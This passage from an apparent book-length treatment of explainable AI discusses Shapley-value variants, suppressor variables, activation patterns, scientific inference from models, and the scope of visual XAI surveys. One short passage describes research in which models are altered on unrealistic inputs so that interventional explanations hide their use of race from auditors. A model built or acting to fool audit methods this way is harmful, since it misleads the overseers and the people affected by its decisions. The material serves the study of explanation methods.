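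Chen and colleagues got a similar improvement by changing the model to an *Elastic Net*, which penalises the squares of the coefficients as well as their absolute sizes. Suppose two genes always have the same level and a combined effect of 2. The coefficients (2, 0) and (1, 1) predict equally well, and the Lasso penalises them equally because both have a total absolute size of 2. Their squares add up to 4 and 2, so the Elastic Net penalises (1, 1) less. With those coefficients, the interventional values are also (1, 1) if both genes are one unit above their mean.

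The interventional values recovered more causal genes from the Elastic Net than from the Lasso, and about as many as the observational values had recovered from the Lasso. Preparing the observational values took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. A biologist can therefore choose a model that spreads weight across correlated genes, then use values that are true to that model. An auditor can't choose a different model, because she has to explain the one the bank already uses.

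The phrase "true to the data" can mislead, because neither formula includes the real outcome. If *f*(*x*) = 2*x*<sub>1</sub> predicted that outcome no better than chance, its observational values would still be 1.2 and 0.8. Frye and colleagues show that as a model approaches the best possible predictor, its observational values increasingly describe what the features reveal about the outcome. They tested this with a random forest that used people's use of ten other drugs to predict whether they had taken LSD. They also trained 1,024 forests, one for each subset of the ten drugs, and measured how much accuracy each drug added on average. These averages agreed with the original forest's observational values. Interventional values can mislead about the data even when the model predicts well, for instance by crediting a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the outcome but removes noise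 from another input.

### Credit for unused inputs

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to observational values because these values break the *Dummy* axiom, which requires that a feature get zero credit if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever the other features are. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of ten features, but the observational values also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that in a fairness review, this could make a model appear to use a feature it does not use.

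Shapley's condition that players who add nothing receive nothing still holds. In the worked example, *x*<sub>2</sub> raises *v* from 0 to 1.6 when it comes first, so it contributes to the game even though it is a dummy in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that a condition on the game is of little use for explaining the model.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) reaches the same conclusion with a causal argument. It distinguishes a feature of an object from the number someone enters into the software. A longer ship is usually heavier, but typing a greater length into the record does not change the recorded tonnage. To find the effect of one input, an analyst should therefore let the others vary as usual, regardless of that input's value, which is what the interventional formula does. The argument does not require knowing how length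 and tonnage are related outside the computer.

Chen and colleagues reply that the Dummy axiom is not useful for every purpose. A biologist is interested in the genes rather than the particular model she trained. The axiom may also be unhelpful to someone looking for indirect discrimination, since a bank can reproduce much of the effect of race by using an applicant's neighbourhood instead.

A harder problem for observational values comes from Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They show that adding a copy of a feature can change the credit of all the others. Suppose someone adds a third column to the worked example that repeats *x*<sub>2</sub>. Now *x*<sub>1</sub> comes first in a third of the orders and adds 2. In the remaining orders it adds only 0.4:

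φ<sub>1</sub> = ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 0.4 ≈ 0.93

Each copy of *x*<sub>2</sub> gets ⅓ × 1.6 ≈ 0.53. The two unused columns together now receive more credit than the only input the model uses, although neither the model nor the information in the data has changed. The interventional values would be (2, 0, 0).

One proposed remedy uses causal knowledge. If analysts know that one feature fully determines another, they can give the first feature all the credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the explanation then depends on how much causal knowledge the analysts supply.

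### Inputs that could not occur

Interventional values have the opposite problem: they require running the model on combinations that may never occur. In the worked example, when *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1, *x*<sub>2</sub> averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. A value below −2 would be more than four and a half standard deviations from that average, yet the interventional formula gives such values a probability of about one in 44. This is harmless for 2*x*<sub>1</sub>, but a neural network might give unpredictable outputs for cases unlike its training data. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label pictures with many random black pixels as dogs. If the method removes pixels by blacking them out, this tendency could strongly affect the explanation for a photograph of a dog.

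Frye and colleagues measured the problem on artificial data with 20 features. In ordinary cases, all 20 were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest model detected every outlier. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features had the five largest Shapley values. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The observational explanations had a far lower error rate. The interventional calculation mixed readings from different cases and so produced artificial outliers.

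The standard somewhat favours observational values, because it comes from how Frye and colleagues generated the data and not from how the forest works. A defender of interventional values could reply that the forest does respond to mixed cases in this way. That answer is reasonable for an engineer testing the forest, but less so for someone who wants to know why one real case was unusual.

More seriously, the interventional method can be deceived. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes work by Slack and colleagues on models that use only a sensitive feature, such as race, to decide realistic cases. By changing how such a model behaves on unrealistic inputs, they could make the method give that feature no credit. An auditor who trusted the result would clear a model that discriminated in every real decision.

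Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data and then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the observational values remained similar. The zero might be correct about which inputs the network uses. But the network may have learned to use other features that reveal a person's sex, so the zero would be a poor reason to call its predictions fair.

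Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". Chen and colleagues think each suits its own purpose, which seems right for the loan and gene experiments. An auditor looking for discrimination has reason to calculate both, because she needs to know which inputs the model uses and what they reveal about the applicants. A randomisation test would not settle the choice, because both kinds of value generally change with the model.

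Users may not know which version their software computes. The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defines it with the observational formula, but the accompanying KernelSHAP software estimates it by treating the features as independent, which gives interventional values. Janzing and colleagues argue that the software is right, not the definition. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP also use the interventional version by default. Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies state which version they use. Dashboards should too, because a bar labelled "SHAP" looks the same for both versions.

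### Explaining a model without running it

An analyst can estimate observational values without access to the model if she has enough of its past predictions. Olsen and Christensen explain that *v*(*S*) is the best prediction of the model's output from the features in *S*, so a regression on recorded cases and outputs can estimate it. They use TabPFN, a neural network that can make predictions for a new table without further training. Its developers trained it on more than 100 million artificial datasets. With a large enough log of ships and risk scores, an outside analyst could estimate observational values for the port authority's model in the same way.

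Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, use similar technology to predict Shapley values directly. They trained their system in four steps:

1. Software generates artificial tables from random diagrams of cause and effect.
2. For each table, it trains a small neural network to predict one of the columns.
3. With full access to that network, it calculates the network's Shapley values.
4. ExplainerPFN learns to predict those values from the table and the network's predictions alone.

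When ExplainerPFN explains a real model, it receives only records and predictions. Fonseca and Stoyanovich compared its results with exact SHAP values for random forests on 11 datasets. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44, and the range was similar for neural networks. In a separate test on health insurance coverage in Alabama, the correlation was 0.32. ExplainerPFN's results for education and income agreed well with SHAP, but it exaggerated the effect of age.

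These values probably should not count as a model explanation. If the log contains only the five ships, ExplainerPFN has to give the same answer for Models A and B. If it treated the two models as equally likely and averaged their interventional values for Cedar, it would assign 0.2 each to silence and the flag, which is wrong for both models.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge that models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values. They describe ExplainerPFN's output as an average over the models that its training makes plausible, and call it "true to the data". Chen and colleagues use that phrase in a different sense. Observational values follow from the data and the outputs of the model in question, whereas ExplainerPFN's output also depends on the artificial tables it was trained on. Fonseca and Stoyanovich also judge ExplainerPFN by how well its output matches the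 SHAP values of real models, which is a standard for model explanations.

"Silence added 0.4 to Cedar's score" is a claim about the port authority's model, whatever method produced it. If it comes from ExplainerPFN, it is best treated as a hypothesis, which the authority could test by rerunning the model with a shorter silence. Fonseca and Stoyanovich present the method mainly as a "triage tool" and recommend checking important findings against methods that have access to the model. They also warn that approximate values could be misused as evidence that a model is fair. A regulator without access to a bank's model could still use these values to decide which applications to ask the bank to rerun.

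## Why a correct account of a model can mislead about the data

A regulator who can rerun a bank's model will learn which inputs it uses. But she may still draw a false conclusion about the borrowers if the model gives a large weight to a *suppressor variable*, which is unrelated to the target and helps only by removing noise from another input.

### A large weight on an unrelated input

Suppose the port authority wants to estimate how much cargo ships of one class carry. More cargo makes a ship sit lower, so the target is the height of the deck above the water, *z*. A laser on the quay measures the deck's height above a fixed mark, but this reading also rises and falls with the tide, *t*, which a separate gauge records. With all heights in metres from their averages, the two inputs are

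*x*<sub>1</sub> = *z* + *t* (the laser)

*x*<sub>2</sub> = *t* (the tide gauge)

A linear model with weights of 1 and −1 recovers the target exactly:

*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> = *z* + *t* − *t* = *z*

The table shows four kinds of arrival, which in this invented port are equally common.

| Ship | Target *z* | Laser *x*<sub>1</sub> | Tide *x*<sub>2</sub> | Output *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> |
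|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, high tide | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Light, low tide | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Heavy, high tide | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Heavy, low tide | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A plot of the tide against the target shows no relationship, because light and heavy ships are equally common at either tide. In a bar chart of the model's weights, however, the tide's bar is as long as the laser's. Both charts are correct, but the plot describes the ships and the bar chart describes the model. The model can't distinguish the two middle ships without the tide, because the laser reads 0 for both.

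An officer who read the bars as facts about shipping might conclude that heavy ships tend to arrive at high tide. An analyst could make the opposite mistake by plotting each input against the target to decide which to keep. She would discard the tide gauge, and the best model she could then build would misjudge one ship in four.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A physiological marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model makes better diagnoses if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who learns that sex influenced the model's decision may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

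### Activation patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) reports that the same mistake was common in brain imaging. Researchers trained a classifier to distinguish two mental states from measurements across the brain, then treated the places with large weights as the ones involved in those states. A surgeon who used a map of these weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

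Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A *forward model* describes how an underlying signal produces the measurements, as in *x*<sub>1</sub> = *z* + *t*. A *backward model* recovers the signal from the measurements, as in *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. The coefficients of a forward model show which measurements contain the signal, while those of a backward model also reflect the noise it has to cancel.

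They therefore convert a linear backward model into the corresponding forward model, whose coefficients they call the *activation pattern*. For a model with a single output *ŝ*, the coefficient of input *j* is

*a*<sub>j</sub> = Cov(*x*<sub>j</sub>, *ŝ*) / Var(*ŝ*)

In the harbour, the output equals *z*, which has a variance of 1 and is independent of the tide:

*a*<sub>1</sub> = Cov(*z* + *t*, *z*) = Var(*z*) = 1

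*a*<sub>2</sub> = Cov(*t*, *z*) = 0

One can also calculate the pattern from the weights, by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the inputs. The laser has a variance of 2, the tide has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1:

*a*<sub>1</sub> = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

*a*<sub>2</sub> = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the other only 0.04. The best linear combination reaches 0.92, but it has to give the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. Choosing the channel with the largest weight would therefore pick the wrong one. The activation pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first channel is informative.

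The pattern achieves this accuracy about the data by leaving out information about the model. It uses only recorded inputs and outputs, so it can't distinguish two models that give the same outputs for those inputs. For the five ships on the harbour map, hours of silence and red marks have a covariance of 1.92 under both Model A and Model B, although Model B ignores silence. An activation pattern is an output display under the classes used here.

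Researchers sometimes treat activation patterns as explanations of a model's decisions. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings of neural activity* uses them to determine which areas of the cortex "contributed to the decision" of its speech decoder. The patterns show which areas' activity correlated with the decoder's output. An area could have a strong pattern even if the decoder gave it no weight.

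### Which methods give credit to a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out algebraically how common explanation methods treat a suppressor. Their target *z* is either 1 or −1. The first input is *z* plus noise, and the second is only noise. The two noises have standard deviations *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> and a correlation of *c*. The best classifier is linear, with weights

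*w*<sub>1</sub> = α

*w*<sub>2</sub> = −α*c* *s*<sub>1</sub>/*s*<sub>2</sub>

where α scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. For a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the unrelated input has slightly more weight than the informative one.

| Method | What it measures | Result for the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | Change in the output when one input changes slightly | Not zero |
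| Permutation importance | Increase in the model's error after shuffling one input | Not zero |
| Partial dependence | Average output with one input set to the same value in every case | Slopes |
| SHAP, both versions | Share of the credit for one output | Generally not zero |
| Counterfactual | Smallest change that reverses the decision | Includes the suppressor |
| Activation pattern | Covariance of the input with the output | Zero |
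| M-plot | Average output among cases that have a given value | Flat |
| FIRM | How much that average varies | Zero |

The last three methods use cases as they occur in the data. Among ships that arrive at high tide, the laser readings are higher by the same amount that the model subtracts, so the average output is the same as at low tide. The other methods either separate the tide from the laser reading or measure what the tide adds once the laser reading is known. Choosing the other version of Shapley values does not solve the problem, because for the light ship at low tide, the interventional version gives the tide all the credit and the observational version gives it half.

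Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues judge the methods by whether they give nonzero scores only to inputs that are, taken by themselves, statistically associated with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement the *statistical association property* (SAP).

The SAP is too strict as a general definition of relevance, because inputs can matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe (2026) illustrate this in *cc-Shapley* with a target that is the product of two inputs. If each input is 1 or −1 at random, neither is associated with the target, but together they determine it completely. A method with the SAP would have to give both inputs a score of zero, and the covariance that defines the activation pattern would also be zero for both.

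Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues studied only linear models with two inputs, and they acknowledge that real suppressors are unlikely to be perfectly unrelated to the target. For example, if heavily loaded ships waited for high tide to enter the port, the tide would help predict the cargo as well as correct the laser measurement. The researchers do not claim to know what score the tide should then receive.

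### Three uses of explanations

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that methods which explain only the model's function cannot serve the purposes people usually want them for. They discuss three: checking models and data for faults, making scientific discoveries, and finding out what to change to get a better result.

"'Why Should I Trust You?': Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier", the paper that introduced LIME, suggests that a doctor could decide whether to trust a diagnosis of flu by looking at the symptoms LIME highlights. If the model used a suppressor, an input that improves predictions by correcting another input, the doctor might see something with no known connection to flu and reject a model that was working well. In a hiring model, the weight on a protected attribute does not show why the model uses it. The attribute may serve as a sign of ability, or it may correct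 another input for an irrelevant difference between groups.

*Feature salience (2026)* makes the same point about watermarks in images. A classifier may have learned that a watermark indicates a certain class, a fault called shortcut learning, or it may only be subtracting the watermark's effect. Attribution scores can be high in both cases, but a model that only subtracts the watermark need not do worse on images without one, just as the cargo model would still be exact in a port with no tides.

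In discovery, a scientist may wrongly pursue a suppressor as a possible cause of a disease. For the third purpose, the difficulty is that changing the record differs from changing the world. If the officer types a high tide into the record of the light ship that arrived at low tide, and leaves the laser reading at 0, the model's output falls from 1 to −1. If the tide really rose, it would lift the deck too, and the output would stay at 1. Neither change would affect the ship's cargo.

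Faithfulness tests do not detect the problem, because the explanations are faithful. Researchers often test an explanation by removing the inputs it ranks as important and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. Removing the tide does make the predictions worse. A simpler model would not help either, because the cargo model is already a single subtraction. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a linear model's weights without knowing how its inputs are related. If the two inputs were independent, weights of 1 and −1 would mean that each supplied its own information about the target.

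### Different senses of "irrelevant"

The tide's weight of −1 nonetheless correctly describes the model. An engineer deciding whether she can disconnect the tide gauge needs to know that weight, and the zero in the activation pattern would mislead her. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues grant that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that a developer may want to know which these are so she can remove the others.

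Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) generalize this reply in *Null importance*. They define several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant and treat them as answers to different questions, not as competing estimates of one quantity. The table applies five of these senses to the tide.

| Sense | The feature is irrelevant if | The tide in the cargo example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Changing it alone never changes the output | Relevant, because the output can change by 2 |
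| Marginal | It is independent of the target | Irrelevant |
| Conditional | It adds no information once the other features are known | Relevant, because it settles the matter when the laser reads 0 |
| Risk-based | The best model without it predicts equally well | Relevant, because the lowest possible error rate rises from 0 to 25% |
| Causal | Changing it in the world would not affect the target | Irrelevant |

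On this view, a gradient that assigns importance to the tide is a correct answer to the functional question, but the SAP tests it as an answer to the marginal one. Raskutti and colleagues advise against benchmarking methods against each other unless they target the same sense of relevance. This is a fair objection to treating the results of Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues as a general ranking of methods. It does not justify the doctor or the scientist in using a functional answer for a question about the disease.

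The difference can affect policy. Raskutti and colleagues point out that demographic parity, a common fairness standard, requires a model's predictions to be independent of a protected attribute. The medical model that corrects for sex can meet this standard while using sex as an input. If a hospital deleted sex from the records to make the model fairer, patients of the sex with the higher normal level would get higher scores even though they were no more likely to have the disease.

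### Model audit and scientific inference

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish model audit from scientific inference by the attitude each requires. An auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against facts or legal standards she already has. She may want to know how it treats combinations of inputs that never occur. A scientist using the model for inference has to trust it, because she wants to learn something from it that she does not know. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend several rounds of audit and improvement before anyone uses a model for inference.

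They also explain why scientists can't read a machine-learning model as they would a traditional one. Each element of a traditional scientific model is supposed to represent something in the world, as the slope of Laura's straight line did. The individual weights of her neural network don't, and the cargo model shows that the weights of a linear model with two inputs may not either.

Freiesleben and colleagues set out five steps for learning from such a model as a whole:

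1. **State the question as a formula.** Laura wants to know the expected maths grade *Y* of students with a given Portuguese grade *X*<sub>p</sub>, or E[*Y* | *X*<sub>p</sub>].
2. **Check that an ideal model could answer it.** The predictor with the smallest possible squared error is *m*(*X*) = E[*Y* | *X*], which uses all the attributes *X* of a student. Averaging it over students with the same Portuguese grade gives the answer, because E[*Y* | *X*<sub>p</sub>] = E[*m*(*X*) | *X*<sub>p</sub>]. Laura also needs to know how the other attributes vary among those students.
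3. **Apply the same calculation to the trained model.** Replacing *m* with the network *m̂* gives the *conditional partial dependence plot* (cPDP), also known as the M-plot:

   cPDP(*p*) = E[*m̂*(*X*) | *X*<sub>p</sub> = *p*]

4. **Estimate it from the available data.** For each Portuguese grade, Laura averages the network's predictions for students with that grade. Few students have very low or very high grades, so she adds six copies of the data in which she shifts every Portuguese grade by 1, 2 or 3 points up or down. She justifies this by the ordinary variation in students' performance and teachers' marking.
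5. **Estimate the error.** Laura calculates confidence intervals for the curve.

The plot is called "conditional" to distinguish it from an ordinary partial dependence plot, which would give every student in the data the same Portuguese grade, however unlikely that grade was for the student. In the cargo example, the ordinary plot for the tide falls from 1 at low tide to −1 at high tide. The cPDP averages one light and one heavy ship at each tide and is flat at 0, which matches the plot of the data.

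Two kinds of error can make Laura's curve wrong. *Model error* is the difference between the curve for the ideal predictor *m* and the curve for the network *m̂*. *Estimation error* is the difference between the network's exact curve and the one she computes from a limited number of students. In her example, most of the uncertainty comes from model error. Her curve rises mainly between grades 8 and 17, but the intervals outside that range are too wide for her to conclude that the relation disappears there.

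Even these intervals may be too narrow. Those that include model error assume that, averaged over many possible training sets, the learning algorithm would produce the ideal predictor. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that nobody can test this assumption. They also estimated the variation by repeatedly resampling the same students, which may understate it. Laura's shifted copies also assume that a student with a grade of 12 is evidence about students with a 9 or a 15.

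### When a model is evidence about the phenomenon

A scientist needs a question that the ideal predictor could answer and a model that comes close to that predictor. A large prediction error does not always mean that the model is poor, because the inputs may contain little information about the target. The method must use enough realistic cases to cover the range she is interested in, and she must estimate both kinds of error.

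Freiesleben and colleagues also allow questions about how the best estimate changes with one input when the others are known. They would answer these with an ICE curve restricted to cases that can occur. For a ship with a laser reading of 0, such a curve correctly shows that the tide matters to the best estimate of the cargo. This is a fact about the data, although it fails the SAP.

For researchers who want a score instead of a curve, *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference (2024)* matches methods to the types of association they can reveal. The choice of method matters because importance based on prediction error measures how much predictions worsen under a particular procedure, such as shuffling an input or training a new model without it. *xplainfi (2026)*, a paper on a software package for such scores, notes that this kind of importance is not a general measure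 of statistical dependence.

A scientist may not need the model. Laura's data include every student's maths grade, so she could average those grades directly for each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues use her only as an illustration and advise against interpreting a model when there is a more reliable way to calculate the answer. They think interpreting a model is most useful when inputs are easy to collect but the target is not. For example, the port authority might have records of 10,000 ships but have inspected only 500. A model trained on the inspected ships could predict likely results for the others, provided the inspectors had not chosen ships unlike the rest.

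### From association to cause

Even a perfect cPDP would show only that students with better grades in Portuguese also tend to have better grades in maths. It would not show whether tutoring students in Portuguese would improve their maths, because both grades might depend on something else, such as the parents' education. A model trained to predict recorded grades learns the associations in the records, and different causal relations can produce the same associations.

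Martin and Haufe show how misleading a correct association can be. In their invented example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and a blood test measures glucose after patients have ignored their doctor's request to skip breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

The diabetes term is 1 for patients who have the disease and 0 for the others, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. If a patient has a glucose level of 135 and the carbohydrate intake was 60, the expected level is 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, and the probability of diabetes is about 66%. If the intake was 100, the expected levels are 125 and 165, and the probability is only about 0.3%, because the breakfast explains the high reading without diabetes.

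Observational Shapley values therefore associate a large breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes. This is correct for a doctor interpreting the test, but it doesn't mean that eating more carbohydrates prevents the disease. Glucose is a *collider*, a variable that two others influence. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the whole population, but they become associated among patients with the same glucose level. The laser reading is also a collider, since it depends on both the cargo and the tide.

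Martin and Haufe propose a causal version of Shapley values, in which the analyst considers what would happen if someone set the other features to their values instead of just observing them. Setting the glucose level would break its connection with diabetes and breakfast, so breakfast gets no credit. To calculate this, the analyst has to know which variables influence which, and she generally can't learn that from data of this kind.

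Freiesleben and colleagues describe some conditions under which a predictive model can still help answer causal questions. If the inputs do not influence one another, have no common causes and are causes of the target, their effects on an accurate model's output are also effects on the target. Experimental data can also help, because researchers can use them to train models that remain accurate when someone intervenes.

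An ordinary partial dependence plot can also show a causal effect if the model is the ideal predictor and its other inputs meet the *backdoor criterion*. Those other inputs must account for every common cause of the plotted input and the target, and none of them may be an effect of the plotted input. The cargo model is an ideal predictor, but one of its other inputs, the laser reading, is an effect of the tide. Its partial dependence plot for the tide therefore slopes steeply, although the tide has no effect on how much cargo a ship carries.

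## How visual analytics came to be counted as explainable AI

Laura studied a neural network to learn about school students. Her work is interpretable machine learning under one influential definition, although she had little interest in the network itself. Tools for reading data came to be called "explainable AI" in a similar way. Definitions, a military research programme, literature surveys and official guidance each included data alongside the model, usually with conditions that are easy to overlook.

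### Definitions that include the data

In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) define their subject as using machine-learning models to extract relevant knowledge about "domain relationships contained in data". The version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* also includes relationships that the model has learned. They consider knowledge relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a problem, and it may take the form of a picture, a text or an equation. They mention "explainable AI" as another heading for work on interpretability.

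A good chart of shipping does not meet Murdoch and colleagues' definition merely by conveying knowledge about data in a picture. In the broadest sense, they write, interpreting data means extracting any information from it, which covers everything from designing an experiment to plotting its results. Interpretability would then hardly differ from data science and applied statistics, so they limit the term to knowledge obtained by means of a machine-learning model. A bar chart of ships by flag does not qualify because it is drawn from the records without a model. Laura's curve does qualify, as does a chart that ranks the columns of a table by fitting a regression to them.

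Murdoch and colleagues also set two standards of accuracy. *Predictive accuracy* is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. *Descriptive accuracy*, which is close to faithfulness, is how well an interpretation method captures what the model has learned. Laura needed both, because a faithful account of a poor predictor would have taught her little about students. They note that descriptive accuracy can matter more in an audit, for example of a model's fairness. Descriptive accuracy doesn't apply to a bar chart of flags, because the chart doesn't describe a model.

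Their account of a data-science project also suggests why people confuse the two kinds of chart. An analyst visualises the data before choosing a model. After fitting the model, she extracts information about what it has learned and displays that in standard charts such as scatter plots and histograms. The same types of chart therefore appear before and after the model is fitted, but only the later ones show what it learned.

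*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ali et al., 2023), a survey in *Information Fusion*, drops the requirement that XAI involve a fitted model. It divides the field into data explainability, model explainability, post-hoc explainability and the assessment of explanations. Data explainability covers techniques for understanding the datasets used to train and design AI models, including exploratory data analysis, which means summarising and plotting records. Under this scheme, a histogram of ships' ages could count as XAI before anyone had trained a model on the data.

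Even in this scheme, the data have to be an AI system's data, so a histogram of ships that no model will ever learn from has no obvious place in it. Lavigne and colleagues, who are defence researchers, used the phrase "data explainability via data exploration" for analysts' exploration of intelligence data in general. Their wording is almost the same as the scheme's, but the data need not be used to build a model.

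### DARPA's explanation interface

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gave XAI much of its vocabulary. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) credits it with formalising the field in 2017 and introducing the idea of an interface between an explanation algorithm and its user. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2020) quotes the two aims of DARPA's XAI programme, which were producing more explainable models without losing much performance and "enabling human users to understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI.

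The first aim is about models, but the second is to help people trust and manage a system appropriately, and many things can do that, perhaps including a training course, a record of past failures or a clearer map. The programme combined the two aims, but later authors sometimes adopted only the second. In *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*, La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023) decline to choose between rival definitions and use "explainability" for all methods that serve the second aim. Read literally, this would include a good deal of ordinary data analysis, although their rules for selecting papers are much stricter.

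DARPA also divided the work into two stages, in which an explainable model generates an explanation and an explanation interface presents it to the user. Cappuccio and colleagues find the same division elsewhere in the literature, for instance in Danilevsky and colleagues' distinction between techniques that produce "rough" explanations and visualisations that present them. The division gave interface designers a recognised place in XAI. A visual analytics group could contribute a better way to show attribution scores without inventing a new attribution method.

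In this arrangement, the interface depends on the first stage for its explanations. If the explainable model calculates that silence added 0.4 to Cedar's score, the interface can show this as a bar, a sentence or a highlighted stretch of the ship's track. If the authority disconnects the explainable model, the officer still has a map, filters and a score, but the interface has no explanation to show.

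A common definition of such interfaces makes the loss easy to miss. Chromik and Butz, whom Cappuccio and colleagues quote, define an explanation user interface as the "sum of outputs" that a user of an XAI system can interact with directly. They add that it may draw on the model itself or on explanation algorithms. The definition requires an XAI system, so it excludes a plain dashboard. But it covers all the outputs together, so a single SHAP panel can be enough for the whole screen to be called an explanation interface.

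The programme's choice of problems brought it even closer to visual analytics. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes two areas, data analytics and autonomous systems. In the first, a learning system looks for events of interest in large collections of mixed media and recommends items to an intelligence analyst, who has to decide which to use as evidence and which to pursue further.

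Analysts of this kind had long used visual analytics, which may have helped make the two fields look like one. However, "data analytics" here refers to the work the AI assists with, and the explanation the analyst needs is the reason for a recommendation. Suppose the system picks one video clip from 10,000. Software that lets her replay the clip, see where the camera stood and list other clips from the same street will help her judge what happened there. To judge whether the recommendation had a good basis, she also needs to know whether the system responded to the people in the clip or, say, to the camera's night-time setting.

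### What the surveys collected

Researchers often learn what a field covers from its surveys, but a survey's inclusion rules may not match what its title suggests.

Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues collected visualisations that support trust in machine learning. They built their search terms by pairing words such as "explain", "explore" and "interact" with words such as "clustering" and "neural network". A pair like "explore" and "clustering" matches many tools for studying data, and two visualisation venues alone returned about 750 publications. They then removed papers that did not explicitly deal with trust in models. They excluded work whose only contribution was to label data, work that used clustering solely to explore data, and exploratory data analysis. Two reviewers judged each of 70 uncertain cases, and a third settled disagreements, which arose in fewer than a fifth of the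 cases. The final collection had 200 papers.

Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren (2023), in *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited*, continued the collection with the same method until September 2023. They reached 542 techniques, which they sorted into 119 categories. Some categories concern the type of chart or the intended users, while others record what each technique helps people to trust. These fall into five levels:

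1. The raw data, including the reliability of their sources.
2. The processed data, including outliers and comparisons between structures in the data.
3. The learning method, including explanation and debugging.
4. The particular model that someone has trained, including its performance.
5. The evaluation and the users' expectations.

The first two levels gave data a formal place in the scheme, on the grounds that faults accumulate. If patients' wrist sensors record grass-cutting and a model's developers take it for a tremor, nothing they do later will make the model's diagnoses trustworthy. A questionnaire also influenced the scheme. Most of its 27 respondents, nearly all of whom had studied computer science or a related field, gave the highest rating to visualising the source of the data and problems with its quality. This shows that they wanted to see the data, but not that seeing it told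 them how a model worked. The questionnaire also did not test whether any display improved their judgement.

In the later survey, 314 of the 542 techniques (58%) fall under "understanding/explanation", which the earlier survey defines as understanding the reasons for a model's behaviour. Some of the other 228 may also explain a model, but under a related category such as debugging or what-if hypotheses. A technique can belong to several categories. More techniques fall under performance (338) than under explanation, and half help users compare structures in data. Only 43 deal with the reliability of sources, and 21 with how people collected the data.

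None of the 119 categories records whether a technique uses an explanation method such as SHAP or LIME. The nearest substitute is the figure of 314, which counts techniques by their purpose rather than by what they compute. The total of 542 counts techniques meant to support trust, and Chatzimparmpas and colleagues describe interpretability and explainability as a small subset of their categories, so it would be a mistake to cite 542 as the number of visual XAI tools.

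Tools for reading data can also enter this collection because the survey counts some methods of arranging data as machine learning. *Dimensionality reduction* takes items with many recorded properties and places them on a flat chart so that similar items lie close together. An analyst might use it to chart 5,000 ships according to 30 properties. Any such chart distorts some of the distances, and a second display can show her where the distortion is worst. That display gives information about an algorithm, so it meets the survey's rules, but she uses it to avoid misreading the chart of ships. The survey assigns 104 techniques to dimensionality reduction and 69 to unsupervised clustering. Some of these may be meant for studying neural networks, since researchers also use such charts to examine a network's internal activity.

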